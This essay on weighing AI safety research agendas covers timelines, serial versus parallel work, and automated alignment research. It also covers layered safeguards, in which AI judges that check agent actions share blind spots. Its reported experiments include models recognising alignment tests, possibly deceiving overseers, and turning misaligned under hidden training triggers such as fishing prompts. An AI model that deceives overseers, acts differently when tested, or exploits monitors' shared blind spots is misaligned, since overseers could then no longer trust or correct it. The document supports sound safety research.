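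Loss also leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Two broader indices of capability show no comparable break in trend. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output. So it would be rash to assume that everything an agenda has to keep up with is now moving seven times as fast.

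Both companies published their curves partly to help slow AI development. Pachocki proposed that developers set limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Under such a rule, the deadline for safety research would depend partly on the progress of that research. An evaluator can add this as a separate case. Suppose the chance that developers wait is 0.2, and that if they do, the medium agenda has a 0.8 chance of being in use before dangerous systems arrive. Its overall chance on the shorter timeline then rises from 0.41 to 0.49 (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.41).

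### How earlier forecasts fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

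Todd's own forecasts also underestimated AI progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He was wrong partly because he had put his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and progress stayed on the faster one. He had also misread benchmark scores. On the kind of curve that benchmarks follow, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

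Knowing about this mistake doesn't always prevent it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards reached an estimated 12 hours, and by early March, Cotra considered her forecasts for software much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

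Some forecasts were accurate, though, and *AI 2027* was too fast. The research group Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but fairly close on most other benchmarks. Todd and most others also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's progress from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027.

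An evaluator should therefore give early dates more weight than most forecasters did in 2025, but shouldn't rule out late ones. The forecasting errors come from one period of accelerating progress, and someone who corrects for them twice will predict dates that are too early. Deadlines also differ between agendas. Benchmark scores have risen faster than people expected while the wider economy has changed little, so an agenda for protecting an AI company from its own automated researchers probably has an earlier deadline than one for managing millions of AI workers in ordinary firms.

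### Serial and parallel work

More money can shorten some lead times but not others. Work is parallel if many people can do different pieces at once, and serial if each step has to wait for the one before it. In a toy model from Nate Soares, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years, and adding people wouldn't speed them up.

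Suppose also that the AI will arrive in 26 years. If researchers start all four long pieces now, they finish with a year to spare. If something makes the AI arrive two years earlier, they fail, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares was answering people who defend research that speeds up AI on the grounds that it helps safety more.

In the model, starting the long pieces two years late is as fatal as losing two years at the end. A funder who accepted the model would therefore make sure that someone was working on each of the four pieces before paying for more of the parallel work.

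Soares thinks that research on the behaviour of existing models can mostly be done in parallel, because many people can make observations at the same time. He expects theoretical work on minds and optimisation to be much more serial. He argues that a field often has to build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation knows them well enough to replace them. If alignment needed three such rounds, a five-year crash programme would not be enough, however many people joined it.

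#### What would break the model

The result depends heavily on assuming that everyone knows the arrival date. If arrival is equally likely at any time between 10 and 40 years from now, a 25-year piece has a 50% chance of finishing first. Moving every date two years closer lowers that chance to 43%, which is a serious loss but not a change from success to certain failure.

The model also assumes that researchers need all four pieces and that a half-finished piece is worthless. A different approach might make one of the pieces unnecessary. Parallel work might shorten the serial work, for example if experiments on current models quickly expose a bad concept that theorists would otherwise have kept using for ten years. If the long pieces took only 20 years each, losing two years out of 26 would not matter.

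These assumptions look different in late 2026 than when Soares made up his numbers, because none of the arrival dates in the table above is anywhere near 25 years away. A research programme that needs 25 serial years can help only if AI progress is much slower than current forecasts suggest, if governments or companies slow it down, or if AI takes over the research and finishes it sooner. Soares himself thought there would be only a handful of years, with luck, between the first rudimentary AGI and the point where alignment has to work.

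### Responding to short timelines

The simplest response is to favour work that produces results soon. When timelines shorten, the quick agenda in the earlier comparison keeps nearly all of its chance of success, so its advantage over the slow one grows from about 1.9 times to 3.3 times.

Some people would favour quick work even more strongly, because few others can help if AI arrives soon. If it arrives in two years, the people already in the field will have done nearly all the human work on making it safe. If it arrives in eight, thousands of newcomers may have joined, and they might have done the agenda's work anyway. Suppose the chance that nobody else would have supplied the result is 0.8 for arrival in two years, 0.5 for four and 0.3 for eight. Weighting the longer timeline by these figures gives the quick agenda 0.28 and the slow one 0.10, so the quick agenda is 2.8 times as good instead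 of 1.9. (These figures replace the single counterfactual in a theory of change, since using both would count the same thing twice.)

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a general version of this argument in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015). He reasoned that extra work has diminishing returns and that more people will probably work on a risk later, so early work on risks that may come soon tends to be worth more. He concluded that the field might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if they were fairly unlikely, because nobody would get a later chance to prepare for them.

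A year earlier, in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord had given reasons for working early and reasons for working late. People far from a danger are "nearsighted" and often work on the wrong thing because they can't see its details, so an hour of work close to the event is usually better aimed. But it is easier to change a field's course early, and the time researchers spend improving their own skills or bringing others into the field also achieves more if they do it early.

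Shorter timelines change how much weight each of these reasons deserves. If someone expects dangerous AI in two years, direct work on current models makes sense because dangerous AI is already close, but a five-year doctoral programme would produce its first graduates too late. If they expect it in eight years, the programme could still be one of the best things to fund.

The argument that few others can help is also weaker than it was in 2015. If AI systems can do useful safety research, they may do an enormous amount of it even in a two-year timeline, and one more human project may add little. This doesn't apply to work that has to happen before anyone can trust AI systems to do the research, or to decisions that companies will leave to people.

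#### Last-minute bets

John Wentworth disagrees with planning around short timelines and would rather follow the shortest path to a real solution, even if it may take too long. The alternative is often a "hail Mary", a desperate long shot. It helps only if time is short and the bet works, and Wentworth thinks the chance of both is seldom high enough to make it the better choice.

Whether Wentworth is right depends partly on the timeline. Suppose a last-minute bet has a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe if AI arrives in two years, and is worthless otherwise. A path to a full solution, which is Wentworth's choice, has a 5% chance of working if AI arrives in eight years and no chance before that. On the longer timeline, the bet's overall chance is 0.5% (0.25 × 2%) and the full solution's is 2% (0.40 × 5%), four times as high. On the shorter timeline, both chances are 1%.

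The more important disagreement is about the 2%. Someone who thinks alignment requires a deep theory will think that is too high. Someone who thinks monitoring and control could keep the first dangerous systems in check for a year or two might say 20%, and the short-term work would then be the better choice on both timelines. Short-term work may also have some value if AI arrives late. For example, a better monitor that a company installs in 2027 would still be useful if superintelligence didn't arrive until 2034.

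Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest against projects whose only merit is speed. It is weaker against ordinary short-term research, and the recent forecasts have weakened it further. Someone who sees only a 20% chance that arrival is eight or more years away can justify a long path only if they expect a great deal from it.

### How AI researchers change lead times

AI is already speeding up research, but lead times shrink less than the tools' speed suggests. In METR's (2026) survey of how AI affects people's work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew people had overestimated such gains before.

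A lead time also includes steps that don't get shorter when AI speeds up research. Suppose an agenda needs four years: two for coding, reading and analysis, one for experiments that must run in sequence, and one for a developer to adopt the result. If AI makes the first part four times as fast, that part takes six months and the whole agenda takes two and a half years, which is only 1.6 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time at all, the agenda would still take two years.

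Adding more AI researchers has limits too. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers help only as far as the work can be divided, coordinated and recombined. More computing power lets a team run more experiments at once, but it doesn't shorten an experiment in which each calculation depends on the previous one. Copies of one model also tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

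These limits slow AI development as well as safety research, so they don't automatically make an agenda late. That depends on which of the two speeds up more. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and an agenda needs three. If AI doubles the pace of AI development but makes the agenda only 1.5 times as fast, both will take two years, and the agenda will lose its one-year margin.

Safety teams could fall behind simply because they have less computing power. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If a safety team's progress followed the same rule, using AI to triple its labour without adding computing power would make it about 1.8 times as fast. A capabilities team that tripled both would be three times as fast.

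#### Three ways to check research

How much an agenda gains depends on how easily people can tell good AI research from bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people check the results. The examples below are agendas and questions that seem to fit each kind.

| Kind of work | How people check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work with a clear metric | A score goes up or down | Reducing a measured rate of sycophancy |
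| Normal science | Experiments, which people have to interpret | Finding out why a lie detector fails |
| Conceptual work | Mostly argument and judgement, because neither experiments nor formal proofs help much | Deciding what would count as a catastrophe |

Research can need deep thought without being conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, made predictions that physicists could test. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles biology or physics, because people have a decent record of judging such work and companies will want AI that does it well. He is more worried about questions that resemble philosophy or forecasting, where people's record is worse.

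Results from 2026 fit this division fairly well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated researchers significantly reduced several alignment failures, working with measurable targets. AI has also started to help with normal science. In a METR project from November, investigator agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. METR found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because something in the alignment tests looks fake. But people chose the question and still had to decide what the answer meant for the tests.

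Mathematics has moved fastest. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents solved one that September, on the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of combined agent time. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important problems by October.

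This result should make an evaluator less confident that difficult theory always takes decades. But the agents had a precisely stated problem and a computer could check the proof, so the result doesn't refute Soares. A theorist trying to define what it means for an AI to share a person's goals must first find the right statement to prove.

Even a clear metric can mislead. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, AI agents repair software and automatic tests check the repairs. METR found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing repairs from recent agents. An automated safety researcher could similarly produce many methods that improve a benchmark score but that no careful engineer would use.

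#### Where human judgement remains the limit

Some critics think Carlsmith draws the line in the wrong place, because normal science depends on conceptual thinking too. One gives an example from neuroscience, where published measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals disagree by about a factor of ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm the disagreement. The critic thinks one method doesn't measure what its users assume, and somebody has to think of that before anyone can test it.

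Carlsmith replies that people could test the explanation once an AI proposed it. The critic answers that this works only when the AI finds something. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's report that a paper has missed a key idea, but nobody can easily confirm a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith doesn't see why this would be harder in alignment than in other sciences, as long as the AI is not deliberately withholding ideas. That is a large condition for safety research, because part of its purpose is to guard against models that deceive their overseers.

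Capabilities research may also remain easier to automate than alignment research. A company can judge capabilities work by revenue or by whether a product works, and can usually try again after a failure. For alignment, it often has to rely on people's judgement, and may not get a second attempt. Carlsmith agrees that the difference could be inherent, and considers restraint in developing AI very important partly for this reason.

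Post-training should therefore gain a great deal from automated researchers, at least for measurable failures. Work on formal proofs should too, including the parts of agent foundations where theorists have settled the definitions. Interpretability and lie detection will probably gain less. AI can build and test thousands of lie detectors, but people still have to judge which answers in the test set are deceptive. Work on definitions, on unfamiliar dangers and on whether a safety argument is good enough will gain least, unless people find better ways to judge it.

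An evaluator can include these differences in the in-time calculation. Suppose the medium agenda gets the 1.6-fold speed-up from the example above, starting now. Two years of work then achieve what would have taken 3.2 years, and the agenda's chances of completion rise from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to about 0.38, 0.68 and 0.85. On the shorter timeline, its total chance of finishing in time rises from 0.41 to 0.56, slightly more than it had on the longer timeline without AI's help. If the agenda needs human judgement at nearly every step and becomes only 1.1 times as fast, the total is about 0.44.

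A proposal that relies on AI systems to do research should state who will check their work and how long each check takes. A team of five reviewers who each need two working days per result can check about 550 results a year, however many the AI produces.

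## Valuing partial success

An agenda that runs out of time usually still produces partial results. Their value depends on how much risk the agenda removes at each stage of completion. Two agendas with the same chance of full success can differ severalfold in value for this reason alone.

### Three shapes of payoff

Pragmatic interpretability produces benefits gradually, because a developer can use each probe or steering vector without waiting for the others. Arb Research identifies this quick, measurable effect as the agenda's theory of change.

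The safety benefits of Scientist AI, the plan for powerful systems that explain the world without pursuing goals, would come in steps, with improvements between steps changing little. Early versions would do little for safety. Once the system could predict the effects of an agent's actions well enough, developers could use it as a guardrail on any agent, however it was built, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. The next step would come when the system could replace agents altogether.

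Using interpretability to prove that a model contains no deception is close to all-or-nothing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, asks whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. An auditor who understands 99% of it can't rule out deception in the remaining 1%.

Suppose three agendas each have a 0.3 chance of stopping a quarter of the way through, 0.3 of stopping halfway, 0.2 of stopping at three quarters and 0.2 of finishing. The table gives illustrative values for how much of the full benefit each would deliver.

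| Payoff | Quarter | Half | Three quarters | Complete | Expected share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Stepped | 0% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

An evaluator can find out which shape applies by asking what a particular user could do with the work if it stopped halfway. A developer's safety team could run half a set of probes but couldn't use half a proof, although another theorist might finish it. "Halfway" should mean that half the product is complete, not that half the budget is spent, because a team that has spent half its money on a lie detector may have only a dataset.

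The value of partial success also depends on what the user wants to claim. One reader of the interpretability post suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception in the rest. The agenda would then be useful before it was complete. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they cover. A third thought it would be enough to know whether deception was high and rising or low and falling, and partial understanding might well show that.

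Researchers can also change how likely an agenda is to succeed and how much success would achieve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it can measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the change by citing Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that recognised tests, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Nanda used to see a low chance that the field would make an enormous difference, and now sees a high chance that it will make a moderate one.

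A gradual payoff isn't automatically better, though. An ambitious plan with a 2% chance of removing 10 percentage points of risk has an expected reduction of 0.2 points, while a modest plan with a 50% chance of removing 0.3 points has an expected reduction of 0.15. If the ambitious plan's chance is 1% instead, its expected reduction falls to 0.1 points, and the modest plan is better. Nobody can measure the difference between 1% and 2%, so this choice rests mostly on judgement.

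### Nines of reliability

For a safeguard, partial success usually means that it works most of the time. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure this in "nines of reliability":

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of success and k is the number of nines. A safeguard that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each additional nine reduces the failure rate by a factor of ten.

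With most products, more reliability eventually isn't worth the cost. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this is not true of existential risks, because a single failure is permanent. They assume for simplicity that the danger recurs at a constant rate. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, civilisation lasts 100 years on average. At 0.1% it lasts 1,000 years, and at 0.01% it lasts 10,000. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the expected lifetime by ten, so the later nines are at least as valuable as the early ones.

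This argument depends heavily on the danger recurring. If nearly all the risk comes from one transition to advanced AI, going from 90% to 99% reliability removes 9 percentage points of risk, while going from 99% to 99.9% removes only 0.9. Other dangers also limit the gain. Suppose they add a 1% yearly chance of permanent catastrophe. Reducing the yearly risk from AI from 1% to 0.1% then raises civilisation's expected lifetime from 50 years to about 91, but reducing it further to 0.01% adds only about 8 more. The argument is a good reason not to stop at "usually works", but it doesn't show that we should spend the same amount on each additional nine of reliability.

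### Layered safeguards

Getting many nines from one method is hard, so developers layer several, which is called defence in depth. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both (0.1 × 0.1), which is two nines. But if the second layer misses half of what the first one misses, 5% get past both (0.1 × 0.5), or about 1.3 nines. Each layer is equally accurate by itself in both cases, but five times as many dangerous actions get through when the layers' misses are correlated.

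Engineers often explain such overlaps by a common cause, such as a power cut that disables two alarms. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, gives the chance that both layers fail as approximately:

P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

The common cause has probability q_cc, and q₁ and q₂ are the layers' chances of failing without it. If q_cc is 2% and q₁ and q₂ are each 10%, both layers fail about 3% of the time. Adding a third layer of the same quality, exposed to the same common cause, lowers this to 2.1%, and adding more such layers can't lower it below 2%. *SAGE* (2026), which applies this reasoning to AI guardrails, warns that layers fail together when they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure.

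#### How far current safeguards overlap

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test set contained 1,119 actions, of which 560 deserved blocking. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Misses separately | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
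|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' result was very close to the 5% in the example above. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. When requests for human review were counted as misses, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent layers.

A layer's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a trio of judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, yet caught two or three that each trio had missed. An evaluator of a new safeguard should therefore measure what it catches that existing ones miss, not just how accurate it is alone.

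These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because nobody was trying to evade them. On one unfamiliar set of actions, the rules missed 53% even without an attacker. Yang also does not call the rules and judges independent, because the test was too small to establish that. Hard cases may explain some of the judges' overlap, but estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%.

Other evidence also suggests that AI judges share blind spots. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites findings that models often agree on the same wrong answers and that judges prefer their own output. Researchers can catch some errors without knowing the right answer by checking whether a model contradicts itself, but this fails when several models hold the same consistent false belief. Overlap can also vary by type of fault, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends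 measuring it separately for each type. For example, an AI that checks code might catch another AI's memory errors but share its mistakes about who may access what.

There is less to measure for methods that shape the model itself. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes, such as early deception or a sudden jump in capability. They judged that three cheap techniques, RLHF, its AI-feedback variant and weak-to-strong generalization, share almost all their failure modes. Debate and representation engineering (changing a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty) looked much more complementary. Both could still fail if models generalized from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

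Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some of its judgements are shaky. They write that iterated amplification, in which people break tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their summary table they mark it as prone to neither. The broad pattern is still plausible, because the three cheap techniques all rely on similar training and on someone being able to evaluate the model's answers.

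### When side results may not add up

Layers add safety only if each one addresses part of the real problem. In a 2025 essay on marginal progress, John Wentworth argued that this condition often isn't met in a field whose central problem is still unsolved. Researchers who pick a side problem don't know what the eventual solution will look like, so they can't assume their piece will fit it. For example, a better monitor of written reasoning contributes nothing to a solution for AI that doesn't reason in text.

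One researcher replied that many fields have no such central problem, giving AI development, medicine and mechanical engineering as examples. In AI development, people improve data, network designs, training methods and hardware mostly separately, and the gains multiply. If four teams each make their part 20% better, the whole becomes about twice as good (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

Wentworth answered that in such fields somebody has already solved the central problem, so only small pieces remain. The researcher pointed out that many people in deep learning didn't recognise this when it happened. So it may be reasonable to bet on an existing approach before anyone knows it is sufficient.

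A mechanical engineer in the discussion described a case in between. In designing a surgical robot, the hard part was usually working out the requirements, such as which tools the robot must hold and how far it must move. If those were wrong, even the best design would fail. In standardised work such as heating and ventilation, engineers know the requirements much better and can make progress through many small improvements. Another participant pointed out that a surgical robot is a single application, and that AI safety might be more like a whole field, such as robotics.

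The main disagreement is about handing research over to AI. The researcher thought careful use of current methods might cut the risk from a handover to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, or considerably lower. The researcher also thought people could judge whether an AI was trustworthy without checking that each piece of its alignment research would apply to future systems. Wentworth thinks a safe handover already requires solving the hard part. People would have to recognise research that only looks good and make sure that the AI's more powerful successors stayed aligned.

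An evaluator who is unsure whether partial results help can discount them rather than ignore them. In the earlier table, 20 of the gradual agenda's 57.5 percentage points come from finishing and 37.5 from stopping early. If there is a 50% chance that unfinished work contributes nothing, but finished work counts either way, the total falls to about 39%, which is still nearly twice the all-or-nothing figure. Someone who fully accepts Wentworth's argument would discount the finished work too, because a complete solution to the wrong problem doesn't help.

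Following his argument, even people who reject his pessimism can usefully ask how many different solutions could use a result. A way to tell whether a model recognises a test would help people who train models, audit them or try to control them, whereas a trick that improves one model's score on one benchmark might help nobody else.

### Partial success that does harm

A partial fix is sometimes worse than none because it hides the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied fixes for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. One proposed fix is to dilute the bad training data with good data.

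In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard test, but with 20% insecure code it reached 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code format.

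Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. The prompt that made the bad behaviour acceptable in training later triggered it, as did some prompts of similar form with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial, but think the fixes may still be worthwhile if developers know their limits.

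A partial fix could increase risk if it also makes the flaw harder to detect. Suppose 20% of models have a dangerous flaw, a test catches it 80% of the time, and the developer holds back every model that fails. Then 4% of all models tested are flawed and get released. Now suppose a partial fix reduces the harm from a flawed model by 60%, but also lowers the test's detection rate to 10%. The share of models that are flawed and get released rises to 18%. Each does 40% as much harm as before, but expected harm per model tested still rises by 80%, from 0.04 to 0.072 times the harm that one released model with the unfixed flaw would cause.

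#### Spending safety on speed

Harm can also increase when a safeguard works as its users believe. Drivers may respond to safer cars by driving faster, an effect called risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* applies this idea to an AI lab that decides how capable a system to release after outsiders have done safety work. RLHF may be an example, since it made models more reliable and may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

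To see how extreme the effect can be, let S be the amount of safety work and C the capability the laboratory chooses. Suppose the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and the laboratory values survival at 1 + C and catastrophe at zero. If S is at least 1, the laboratory's best choice is C = S − 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
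| 4 | 3 | 47% |

More safety work leads to more deaths because it makes a dangerous product worth releasing. The result changes if capability stops being useful beyond some point. If the laboratory never wants C above 3, the chance of survival rises to 69% when S is raised to 8, and to 90% when S is raised to 30. Aeroplanes probably followed this path. There would be few crashes if planes were still too dangerous for anyone to fly, but once people were flying, further safety work made each flight much safer.

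The model doesn't show how large the effect is for AI. The effect is most worrying when a small safety gain allows a large increase in capability or a much wider release. Competition can have a similar effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces a model of rival companies in which deployed AI can remain just as risky after a safety breakthrough.

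The value of a partial method also depends on the developer's motives. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that shares safety advocates' concerns but is in a hurry. It will choose the safeguards that remove the most risk for the burden they impose, so less burdensome methods help. A developer that mainly wants to satisfy regulators, staff or the public may choose whatever looks convincing and put its effort into "safety theater". A partial method is more likely to do good with such a developer if outsiders can check that it works.

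Researchers can reduce the risk of false assurance by studying where their method fails and publishing those findings with the method. If an agenda's output will inform release decisions, an evaluator should expect some of the budget to go to this work. The evaluator can then estimate the harm from false assurance separately and subtract it from the benefits of partial success. The result may be negative.

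### By-products

An agenda that never produces a working safeguard may still be useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that research can identify dead ends and reveal new hazards. The table gives a test for four common by-products.

| By-product | When it has value | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Negative results | Others would have spent time on the same idea | A team that drops or changes a project because of them |
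| Tools and datasets | Safety researchers lack a good alternative | Regular users outside the original team |
| Trained people | They would not otherwise have done useful safety work | Where they would have gone, and where they go next |
| Evidence for policy | Somebody with power lacks it and could act on it | A rule or release decision that relies on it |

Negative results help only if others hear about them. Google DeepMind's disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders were useful partly because many other people were working on the same method. A negative result saves less effort when nobody else plans to study the subject.

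Evidence of a danger can be valuable even without a solution. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective measures if they act early but leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Clear evidence could let them act sooner.

Publishing a warning can also backfire if it encourages rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a warning that prompts defensive action, which lowers the chance of an accident, but may also lead a rival to speed up research that makes an accident more likely. If the defence removes 1 percentage point of risk and the rival's research would add 4, the warning does net harm when the rival is more than 25% likely to respond this way.

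Almost every agenda trains people and produces some code, so by-products can easily become an excuse for funding anything. The evaluator should count only what an agenda adds beyond an ordinary alternative use of the money. If an agenda's by-products are worth 0.03 points of risk reduction and those of a typical safety project are worth 0.025, only the 0.005 difference favours the agenda. It also helps to list the expected by-products and their likely users before the work starts, since researchers can always find something to praise after a project fails.

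If by-products make up most of an agenda's value, funders should compare it with projects that pursue those by-products directly. A grant that trains four researchers while they work on a hopeless method is hard to justify if a training programme could prepare ten for the same price.

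## Estimating capability spillovers

Safety research can also add to risk by making more capable AI arrive sooner. A capability spillover is an increase in AI systems' general capabilities caused by research meant for safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a capabilities externality. They don't consider it always harmful, because a more capable model avoids some accidents and can help people make wiser decisions. But such a model is also more useful to an attacker and could be harder to control. The main worry is that dangerous systems will arrive earlier, leaving everyone else working on safety less time to prepare.

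### Four channels

| Channel | Example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| A method makes models more useful | Training on human ratings improves answers to ordinary requests | Capability tests before and after |
| An insight improves training or design | A finding about how a network copies patterns inspires a new architecture | Design decisions that depend on the finding |
| Safety work makes a product saleable | A chatbot that rarely embarrasses its owner can go on general release | Users, revenue and investment after release |
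| People move to capability teams | Researchers who developed a method for safety reasons put it into products | Where former staff work |

The other channels can matter more than the first, which evaluators tend to think of because it is the easiest to measure. For example, a defence against jailbreaks may add nothing to a model's reasoning but still lead a bank to buy the model, and the revenue then funds the next one.

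Spillovers can also come from a project's tools. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a team that built text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. The effect was small because other tools already gave similar speed-ups, but it was unrelated to the team's research question, so an evaluator who looked only at that question would have missed it.

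For the last channel, only moves that the agenda caused should count. If an engineer would have joined a capability team anyway, the move is not a spillover, though the training the agenda provided might be.

### Measuring safety and capability together

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report how every new method affects both a safety metric and general capability. Suppose a team starts with model A. Model B scores higher on safety and the same on capability, which is a clear improvement. Model C scores higher on both. The team can't yet say whether its method helped, because a model as capable as C but built without the method might have been just as safe.

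The comparison therefore needs a baseline, which the team can get by plotting safety against capability for many ordinary models. A simple way to write the result is:

Differential gain = change in safety − (slope × change in capability)

The slope is how much the safety score usually rises for each extra point of capability. If it is 0.5, three invented methods might compare like this:

| Method | Change in capability | Change in safety | Expected from capability alone | Differential gain |
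|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Capability only | +6 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Mixed | +4 | +5 | +2 | +3 |

The safety-only and mixed methods have the same differential gain, but the mixed method also makes the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika would accept that either method improves the balance between safety and capability. They suggest that more cautious researchers should aim for methods with almost no effect on capability.

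They again use anomaly detection as their example, plotting performance on it against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. More accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies too, so a team could report progress on this safety metric just by building a better image classifier. One method in the plot improved anomaly detection only by raising accuracy, which left the model no safer than its accuracy would predict. But the plot also showed that researchers can improve anomaly detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

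The procedure takes little effort and catches the most obvious problem, but it covers only the first channel, and its results depend on which capability tests the evaluator chooses. A method that leaves every score unchanged but halves the cost of training is a large capability advance, because a developer can spend the savings on a bigger model. The evaluator should therefore ask about cost and speed as well as scores.

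#### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a form of 15 questions that researchers can attach to a paper, to cover the effects that a plot can't show. Eight questions are about how the work would reduce existential risk and how fragile the results are, six are about capability, and the last is for anything else. The capability questions cover whether the work advances tasks that capability researchers already study, whether it helps with general goals such as efficiency or planning, and whether any safety gain is a by-product of greater capability. The "red teaming" question requires researchers to name a way their own work could speed up AI or bring catastrophe closer.

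Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge some possible downsides in the example sheets they completed. In the sheet for a paper on adversarial training, which makes image models harder to fool, they note that the method lowers ordinary accuracy and raises training costs, but that other researchers had used it to improve language models. In the sheet for a method of finding hidden "trojan" behaviour in a network, they note that reliable detection could lead armed forces to trust AI more and use it in weapons. They had helped write some of the papers they assessed, and they generally concluded that the work improved the balance between safety and capabilities.

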